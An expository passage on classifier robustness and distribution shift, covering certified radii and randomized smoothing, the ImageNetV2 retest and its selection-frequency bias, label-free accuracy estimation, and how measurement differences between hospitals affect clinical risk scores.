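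Calculating the certified radius this way takes only one run of the network, but it needs an accurate value for L. If the usual layer-by-layer product is 30,000 times too large, the certified radius is too small by the same factor. Engineers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so that L is at most 1, and train them to leave large gaps between scores. The method does not suit standard attention layers, which are central to language models, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

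### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new, smoothed classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier, without needing its Lipschitz constant. To label a photograph x, the smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on the noisy copy and records the label. It repeats this many times and predicts the most common label.

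Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

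For two classes, the proof is based on the worst base classifier that could have produced these votes. Changing the photograph by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give label A to 90% of the original cloud, the one that gives A the fewest votes after the move is linear, with a boundary at right angles to δ. To have 90% of the cloud on one side, this boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the photograph. A move of 0.64 therefore puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and splits the vote evenly. After any shorter move, A still has a majority, and it does at least as well with every other base classifier that fits the original votes. Because the linear classifier ties at 0.64, the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the base classifier.

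No one can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it, using 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p_A. This method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. They then set p_B to its highest possible value, one minus the lower bound. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If 900 of 1,000 do, the radius falls to about 0.55. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure makes no prediction.

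The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. More noise therefore allows larger radii, but it lowers accuracy by hiding details that the base classifier needs.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network used alone. When the smoothed classifier makes everyday predictions from only a few copies, an attacker may be able to make it abstain with a change slightly smaller than R.

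### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The standard score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

Later methods improved on this by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, to clean the images before classification. This helps because a base classifier trained on ordinary photographs does badly on noisy ones, but the cleaned images still contain errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on especially harmful examples of these errors and reached 74% at radius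 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 95% confidence interval for the 64% figure runs from about 54% to 73%. Their result is clearly above the 2019 one, but their five-point lead over an earlier diffusion method could be due to chance.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound score lower, but sampling error cannot invalidate their guarantees. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters. It reached 22.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network in their comparison. A second version reached 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

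ImageNet results at radius 1.0:

| Work | Guarantee | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 99.9% confidence per image | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% confidence per image | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | certain | 41% | 22.4% |

Smoothing is also slow. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, so a standard set of 50,000 would take over 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (2026) speeds this up by training a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrating its predictions so that the radii hold with high probability.

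*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with linearization, the shortcut from the battery example, and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reports 81% certified accuracy at a radius where the best earlier method had 29%. This radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so it is not comparable with the radii in the table. But linearization can give a very inaccurate estimate of how noise affects a ReLU network, so a radius calculated this way is a strict guarantee only if the calculation also bounds the linearization error.

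### What a certificate does not cover

A certified label is stable but can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the time of prediction, and no current method comes close. Certified accuracy accounts for correctness, but only as an average over test images with known labels.

The opposite problem arises when some images within the radius have a different true label. The digit classifier with a proven guarantee, for example, still labeled altered 3s as 3s when they no longer were. For photographs, the radii in the table are probably too small for this to matter much. A change of length 1.0 can move one pixel value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

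However, the small radii exclude many harmless changes. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 5% of the full range is a change of length 19.4, about 30 times the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. A person would hardly care about the difference, and the classifier may well handle it correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. The same is true of a slight tilt of the camera, which changes many pixel values at once.

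### The probability of a flip under natural changes

*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) proposes covering such changes by describing what is likely to happen to the input and calculating how often the label would flip. It defines robustness as one minus the flip probability, and the distribution of changes can differ from one input to the next. In one example, a customer objects to being rejected by an insurer's model, and the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision.

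Other researchers had proposed using the distance to the nearest counterfactual, the closest input with a different label, as a general measure of robustness. Scher and Trügler argue that this distance does not measure robustness to natural changes, for two reasons. The first is that it ignores the shape of the boundary. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" only if two inputs are both positive, and each input has independent noise of standard deviation 1. The points (1, 10) and (1, 1) are both 1 away from the nearest "no". But the label flips 16% of the time at (1, 10), where realistically only the first input can turn negative, and 29% of the time at (1, 1), where either can.

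The other reason is that errors are rarely the same size in every direction. If a straight boundary is 1 unit away and the noise towards it has a standard deviation of 0.5, the label flips 2.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it flips 31% of the time. One correction is to use the probability density of the noise at the nearest counterfactual, which accounts for uneven noise but not for the corner, because the density is the same for (1, 10) and (1, 1).

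In tests on two small standard datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar signals, flip probability and distance to the nearest counterfactual ranked some predictions differently. How well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the natural changes. A more realistic test used a neural network that takes ten weather variables and predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 km. The weather dataset includes ten alternative estimates for each time, which Scher and Trügler used to work out how the input errors vary together. The flip probability was close to zero for most predictions and never above one half. The distance to the nearest counterfactual does not provide this information. But flip probability doesn't depend on whether a forecast is correct, so a model that never predicts low visibility would have a flip probability of zero for every forecast.

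Random sampling can estimate the probability of a flip even for models with many inputs, because the error of the estimate depends on the number of draws, not the number of inputs. Randomized smoothing estimates this kind of probability for photographs with 150,528 pixel values. Scher and Trügler also use random sampling but consider it suitable only for models with few inputs, because exploring the surroundings of a point takes too many samples when there are many. This seems too pessimistic, although very rare flips do require many draws. The harder problem for photographs is describing natural changes realistically. Independent noise on every pixel is easy to simulate but looks nothing like the effect of tilting a camera. The weld study avoided this problem by varying only brightness, rotation and tilt, and one could count label flips over the same 1,000 combinations. Benchmarks of corrupted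 images use a similar idea, but they average over a whole test set and so don't show which individual predictions are fragile.

### How wrong the model's distribution can be

A prediction can also be fragile because the model learned from too little data or from the wrong population, even if the input is exact. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) measures how much error of this kind the model can have before its prediction changes. Unlike certificates and flip probabilities, this method changes the model and keeps the input fixed.

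It applies to generative classifiers, which assign a probability p(c, f) to every combination of a class c and a set of features f. For given features, the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. To represent errors in p, Detavernier and De Bock mix it with another distribution p*:

(1 − ε)p + εp*.

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of p* lets another class draw level. The most damaging p* puts all its probability on the runner-up class together with the observed features. If p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of the top two classes with these features, the runner-up draws level when (1 − ε)p₂ + ε = (1 − ε)p₁. Solving for ε gives

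ε = (p₁ − p₂)/(1 + p₁ − p₂).

In a classifier with two classes, suppose p₁ is 0.06 and p₂ is 0.02 for one set of features, so the classifier is 75% confident and ε is 0.038. For another set, p₁ is 0.006 and p₂ is 0.0001, so the classifier is 98% confident but ε is only 0.006. The second prediction is less robust despite the higher confidence because its features are rare. The model gives them a total probability of 0.0061, compared with 0.08 for the first set, so a small error in the distribution can overturn the prediction.

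Detavernier and De Bock then tested whether robust predictions are more often right. They used artificial data with three classes and four features, and naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They trained 100 classifiers for each combination of training set size (25, 50 or 100 examples) and distribution shift between training and test data (three levels). They ranked the 1,000 test predictions by robustness and measured the accuracy of the most robust 10%, 20% and so on. They did the same with five common measures of uncertainty, including the classifier's stated confidence and the ensemble method that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

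With 100 training examples and no shift, robustness did about as well as the uncertainty measures. As the training sets got smaller and the shift grew, the uncertainty measures became much worse at picking out correct predictions, while robustness still did well in all but the most extreme case. The results for robustness also varied less from one training set to another. Detavernier and De Bock cannot yet fully explain this. Rare features are a plausible explanation, because a small training set contains few examples of them, and the classifier's confidence is least trustworthy when it has seen few examples.

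This is direct evidence that robustness and correctness are linked, but it comes from a very simple setting. The four features have only 72 possible combinations, and all the tests used the same artificial test distribution. Most image classifiers calculate the probability of each class given the photograph and have no joint distribution to perturb. Even if a classifier had one, the probability of any exact photograph would be so small that every ε would be close to zero. Detavernier and De Bock leave deep networks, continuous features and real data to future work.

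## ImageNet retested: the same classifiers on new photographs

Researchers usually compare image classifiers by their accuracy on a fixed set of test photographs. By 2019 they had been reusing the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years. If the scores are reliable, the same classifiers should be equally accurate on new photographs collected in the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected such photographs, and every classifier they tested was less accurate on them.

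### Rebuilding the test sets

ImageNet's makers searched sites such as Flickr for photographs of each class, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps with Flickr photographs from about the same years. They showed workers grids of 48 photographs that mixed new ones with some of the ImageNet originals, and at least ten workers judged each photograph. They measured each photograph's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who selected it. For each class, they then drew ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

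The result was a set of 10,000 photographs, now known as ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labeling themselves and produced 2,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10:

| Test set | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | best on the old test set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
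| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | best on the old test set | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain drops this large. If a classifier is right on 75% of all such photographs, its score on a random sample of n has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/n). That is 0.43 points for 10,000 photographs and 0.19 for the 50,000 in the original test set. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.43² + 0.19²), or 0.47 points, so an 11-point drop is more than 20 standard errors. Even the 2.9-point drop on CIFAR-10 is about six standard errors.

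### Why overfitting is an unlikely cause

Overfitting to the test sets was the obvious possible explanation for the drop in accuracy. Researchers keep the designs that score well, so some of the progress might come from settings that happen to suit those particular photographs. One classifier's drop isn't enough to tell overfitting from harder new photographs, but Recht and colleagues had dozens of classifiers from a decade of research. The latest ones came after the most rounds of selection. If overfitting were the cause, it should have inflated their old scores the most, and their lead over earlier classifiers should have shrunk on the new photographs.

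Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the lead grew. The ImageNet scores lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old photographs came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.69 points. This is strong evidence against the worst form of overfitting, in which progress is limited to the old test set. But overfitting could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy on the new photographs by about the same number of points.

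Harder photographs alone could produce such a line. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each photograph has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier is right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

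Φ((s − μ)/√(1 + σ²)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy puts it on a probit scale and gives (s − μ)/√(1 + σ²). This is linear in s, so the classifiers' probit accuracies on any two test sets form a straight line when plotted against each other. If σ is 1 and the new photographs are harder by 0.5 on average, every classifier loses 0.5/√2, or 0.35, on the probit scale. A classifier with 84% accuracy drops to 74%, and one with 60% drops to 46%. In ordinary percentages, the slope between these two classifiers is 1.16, close to the 1.11 for ImageNet.

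The group built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, with higher selection frequencies, to find out how much the choice of photographs matters. They also removed incorrectly labeled photographs from all three sets by hand. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the main set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and by 3.2 points on the set with an average of 0.85. It rose by 2.1 points on the set with an average of 0.93. This 14-point range is about as large as the range in accuracy among all the networks that came after AlexNet and its close equivalents.

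### How noisy votes made the new photographs harder

Matching the selection frequencies was meant to make the new photographs as easy to classify as the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it failed to do so, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency.

Suppose photographs are either clear or ambiguous, and each worker selects a clear one with probability 0.9 and an ambiguous one with probability 0.5. A clear photograph then gets exactly 8 votes out of 10 about 19% of the time, and an ambiguous one about 4% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet photographs are clear, because workers have already filtered them once. Then 97.5% of the ImageNet photographs with 8 votes are clear, and their average true selection frequency is 0.89. If only 20% of the unfiltered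 Flickr candidates are clear, then 52% of those with 8 votes are clear, and their average is 0.71. Replacing an ImageNet photograph that has 8 votes with a Flickr photograph that has 8 votes therefore tends to make the test harder, even though the votes are unbiased.

Engstrom and colleagues checked this explanation by collecting 40 fresh votes for each new photograph and for a sample of the old ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. In the votes that Recht and colleagues had used for matching, the new photographs had a slightly higher average, 73% to 71%. The earlier data also fit the explanation, because the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, which made the measured frequencies noisier.

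They then estimated how the classifiers would have done if the new photographs had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the photographs according to the 40 votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 votes are noisy, and statistically modeling the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By this estimate, the bias caused about 70% of the original drop.

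The correction lowers the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so later classifiers now gain about as much on the new photographs as on the old. This is still evidence against the worst form of overfitting, in which they would gain less on the new ones. Overfitting could still explain part of the remaining 3.6-point gap, as could real differences between the photographs. Another possible cause is that the old photographs passed two rounds of judging, years apart, and the new ones only one. The correction also doesn't model differences in how readily workers select any photograph.

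After the correction, much of the ImageNet drop looks less like a fault in the classifiers, because people also choose the expected label less often for the new photographs. For CIFAR-10, however, Recht and colleagues found no significant difference in average human accuracy between the old and new images that were hardest for the models, so the new ones seem to be harder only for the classifiers.

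### Accuracy on the line

Some other kinds of shifted data also produce a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy under many kinds of distribution shift. They measured the fit on the probit scale with R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training data.

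On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Recht and colleagues also tested one adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images, and it fell almost exactly on the line. Training on different data sometimes moves a model off the line. ImageNet classifiers that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between its old and new test sets than the line predicted.

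When accuracy on the new data is linearly related to accuracy on the old data, the model that scores best on the old data is probably also the best choice for the new data, though its score will differ. This relationship doesn't hold for every shift. In a collection of breast-cancer tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44.

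A simplified version of their explanation uses two measurements, A and B. Measurement A averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of variance 1. Measurement B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with noise of variance 0.01. Each average is one standard deviation from zero, so a classifier that uses only the sign of A and one that uses only the sign of B are each right 84% of the time. If a shift doubles both variances, both classifiers fall to 76%. If it instead adds noise of variance 1 to each measurement, the A classifier still falls to 76%, but the B classifier falls to 54%.

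Models' accuracies on the original and shifted data stay on a line if the shift magnifies variation already in the data, but can scatter if it adds a new kind of variation. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the added noise the same variances and correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93.

Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together produce this negative correlation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a weaker failure for data pooled from several sources, when the mix of labels from each source changes. Across five training runs, accuracy on the model's worst group in familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on shifted data. Five runs are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the size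 of the shift was a much better predictor.

### Equal scores, different models

The classifiers that used A and B were equally accurate until noise was added. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the pixelated ones.

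D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training procedure and the usual test leave many equally good models, and arbitrary details determine which one results. In their example from epidemiology, a standard model has infections growing at first at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.5 per day and D is 5 days, but also if β is 0.35 per day and D is 20 days. Early case counts look the same in both epidemics, but each person infects 2.5 others in the first and 7 in the second, so the forecasts for the peak are very different.

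Medical networks can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Performance varied more among them on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 test images came from the new camera type, which adds noise, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007).

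These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different accuracies, so small departures from the line hardly affect R². The 50 copies of ResNet-50 all have about the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the differences in their accuracy on shifted photographs are departures from the line. Their size depends on the shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was only 0.2 points. But two copies still gave different labels to 51% of the photographs on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

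### Estimating accuracy without labels

Anyone can count such disagreements without knowing the correct labels. This is useful after a model's release, when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but this works only if the model is still calibrated on the new data, and it often isn't after a shift.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

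1. Measure the model's accuracy on labeled data of the familiar kind.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of these examples above it equals the accuracy.
3. Apply the same threshold to the new, unlabeled data. The share above it is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model labels ten familiar photographs with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.45, and gets eight of them right. Eight photographs also have confidences above a threshold of 0.65, though they needn't be the eight correct ones. On ten new photographs, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40. Six are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the confidences would have given an estimate of 70%.

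In tests on natural shifts of ImageNet, the best version of this method was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It was much less accurate when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. On four datasets of this type, average errors ranged from 7 to 18 points.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead measured the agreement between pairs of networks, the share of inputs to which both give the same label. They plotted each pair's agreement on new data against its agreement on familiar data. When the networks' accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore estimate the accuracy line from agreement, without labels for the new data, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from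 its accuracy on familiar data.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line on the probit scale has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. An accuracy of 76% on ImageNet is 0.706 on this scale, so the estimated accuracy on the new photographs is 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, or 66%. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 64%, so the estimate is two points too high.

Baek and colleagues compared a refined version of their method with average thresholded confidence. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

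| New data | Agreement between networks | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 |

On the tissue and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Users can therefore tell that the estimate is unreliable when the agreement points are scattered, which they can't do with thresholded confidence. The method needs several networks, though saved copies from different stages of one training run can be enough. It also depends on the agreement and accuracy lines matching, a regularity that nobody has fully explained and that doesn't hold for other types of model, such as random forests. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*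 (2024) adapts the approach to foundation models, large pretrained networks used as the starting point for many tasks.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Unlabeled data can be consistent with very different accuracies. Suppose half the patients in a training set are sick. A spot appears on the scans of 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones, and a classifier labels everyone with a spot as sick. Its accuracy is 80%. At a new clinic, 84% of the scans have a spot. Two explanations fit this equally well:

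- More patients are sick, 90% instead of half, and the disease looks the same as before. The classifier's accuracy is then 88%.
- Spots are more common, but they mean the same as before: a 75% chance of disease with a spot and 12.5% without. The accuracy is then 77%.

The scans alone don't show whether accuracy has risen by eight points or fallen by three. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the classifier, unlabeled data determine its accuracy only if assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier. Thresholded confidence avoids the problem by assuming that the old threshold still works, and the agreement method assumes that the two lines still match.

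*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict accuracy without labels, found that these methods fail when the mix of groups changes and the training data contain a strong spurious correlation, such as one between an animal and its usual background. This is probably because networks that rely on the same misleading clue can be confident and agree with one another even when they are wrong. The methods did much better when the groups had no such correlation. In those cases, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.68 and 0.92 for one method based on agreement.

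An outside model may help estimate a classifier's performance if it doesn't rely on the same clues. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's probabilities with those of a foundation model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, then measures how closely the classifier agrees with the combined prediction. This gave substantially better estimates than earlier methods on a range of datasets, but it can't reveal errors that both models make.

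Detecting that the inputs have changed is easier than estimating accuracy, but it does not show whether accuracy has fallen. In experiments on income and hospital readmission data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on foundation models for tables of data, found shifts that did not reduce accuracy, so a detector that responds to every shift would raise false alarms. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most existing methods also make strong assumptions about where a change comes from, often that only the mix of inputs has changed and each input still means the same thing. In practice, the population and the quality of the data can change at the same time.

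## A clinical risk score when hospitals measure differently

A clinical risk score is a formula that turns a patient's measurements into the probability of an outcome, such as developing diabetes within six years. Hospitals can take these measurements differently. One might weigh its patients and average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while another asks patients what they weigh and takes a single reading in a busy clinic. Because developers fit the score to data measured one way, its predictions can be wrong at a hospital that measures differently, even if the patients and the disease are the same.

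### The simplest case

Suppose an outcome y equals bx, where x is an exact measurement, and developers learn b from exact data. In use, the model receives w = x + u, where u is a random error unrelated to x, so it predicts bw. The method from the battery example would give the spread that u adds to the prediction. The calibration slope instead shows whether high and low predictions are right on average. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to outcomes against predictions. If the slope is 1, two groups whose predictions differ by 10 have outcomes that also differ by 10 on average. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme.

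The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. The covariance of bx and bw is b²var(x), because u is unrelated to x. The variance of bw is b²(var(x) + var(u)). Therefore

calibration slope = var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

If x has a standard deviation of 1 and u of 0.5, the slope is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Patients predicted to be 10 units above average turn out to be only 8 above, because very high readings tend to include a positive error.

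Now suppose the development data contain the same amount of error. The best coefficient for predicting y from w is then 0.8b, so the model predicts 0.8bw. The covariance between the predictions and the outcome is 0.8b², the variance of the predictions is 0.64b² × 1.25 = 0.8b², and the calibration slope is 1. Noise therefore harms calibration only when it differs between development and use. More generally, if r is var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)) in each setting, the calibration slope is r in use divided by r in development. A model developed on noisy data and used on exact data has a slope of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so its predictions are too close to the average.

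Noise still makes predictions less accurate. With b = 1, the mean squared error is 0.25 for the model trained on exact data and used on noisy data, and only a fifth lower, at 0.20, for the model trained and used on noisy data.

How sensitive the risk score should be therefore depends on the instrument as well as the disease. A response of b per unit is correct when readings are exact but too strong when they are noisy.

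### Three kinds of measurement error

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction*, studied this mismatch in logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the inputs and is widely used for clinical risk scores. They describe how a cruder measurement W relates to a more precise one, X, as

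W = ψ + θX + ε,

where ε is random error. This covers three kinds of error:

- With random error, ψ is 0 and θ is 1. An example is a scale whose readings vary slightly up and down.
- With systematic error, ψ shifts every reading or θ stretches or shrinks them. A glucose monitor from a new manufacturer may read consistently higher, and heavier people may understate their weight by more.
- With differential error, ψ, θ or the size of ε differs between patients who have the outcome and those who don't. For example, doctors may weigh the patients they are worried about and ask the others for their weight.

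Luijken and colleagues simulated 432 combinations of these errors. For each, they used 2,000 patients to develop the model and 2,000 to validate it, and they repeated the validation 10,000 times. They measured discrimination with the c-statistic, the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For logistic regression, they calculated the calibration slope on the log-odds scale.

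Results with one predictor and only random error:

| Error in use | C-statistic in development | C-statistic in use | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger than in development | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| the same | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| smaller than in development | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

The errors had standard deviations of 0.5, 1 or 2, compared with 1 for X. Each row combines three pairs of these values. For the same pairs, the ratio derived above averages 0.43 in the first row and 2.7 in the last, so the simple linear case explains most of the effect.

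With a slope of 0.38, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 63%. With a slope of 3.11, patients with a predicted risk of 60% have an actual risk of about 78%. In the second case, the model ranks patients better than it did in development, but its probabilities are badly miscalibrated. This can happen when researchers validate a model on data from a clinical trial, where measurements are often unusually precise.

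By contrast, adding a systematic error of 0.25 to every reading when the score was used left the c-statistic unchanged but made predicted risks too high overall. When random error was also larger in use, the excess was 0.22 on the log-odds scale, or about five percentage points for a risk near 50%. In one test of differential error, readings in the development data were noisier for patients with the outcome, while readings in the validation data were equally accurate for all patients. The c-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.707, and the calibration slope was 1.86.

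Luijken and colleagues conclude that developers should measure patients the way hospitals will, even if they could measure more precisely. When that isn't possible, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) offers a way to estimate beforehand how an expected difference in measurement will affect predictive performance. Inferring a measurement difference from a poor calibration slope is much harder, because overfitting also produces slopes below 1, and a difference in patients can look like a difference in measurement.

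### When the timing of tests is an input

Hospitals also differ in what they measure and how often, and these choices carry information. Frequent blood tests may mean that a doctor is worried, so the number of tests can help predict death whatever the results are. At another hospital, frequent tests may be routine.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested how well such patterns transfer. The models predicted deaths in hospital from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care. They were trained on 7,762 patients at one institution, then tested on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. The c-statistics were:

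| Inputs | Same institution, later patients | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends, and timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

When the models were trained at the original institution alone, trends helped everywhere, but timing and frequency helped only at that institution. Adding timing and frequency made the predicted probabilities slightly worse at the other hospitals when Pike weighted those hospitals equally. When the models were trained on patients from many hospitals, timing and frequency helped both at hospitals left out of the training and at the original institution, where they still helped after the training set was cut to 7,762 patients. A likely explanation is that data from one institution contain too few ways of measuring patients for a model to learn which patterns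 are local.

Pike also deleted about three quarters of each patient's measurements and varied which ones remained. With the same patients and number of measurements, spreading the measurements over the 48 hours instead of choosing them at random reduced log loss (a penalty for inaccurate probabilities) by 0.043 for the model that used their timing and frequency, but by only 0.007 for the model that didn't. With fewer measurements, the timing model lost its advantage, but retraining on equally sparse records restored it. As with random error, matching the conditions in development and use solved much of the problem.

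### Finding the worst group of patients

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a way to estimate, before a hospital adopts a model, how much a change in practice could worsen the model's predictions. The method uses only data from the original hospital. The user chooses which variables may shift, such as whether doctors order a blood test, and which must keep the same distribution, such as age. The user also chooses a group size, and the method finds the group of patients of that size with the highest average error.

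Suppose a dataset has 25 patients in each of four categories, with these error rates:

| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 2% |
| Older | 30% | 12% |

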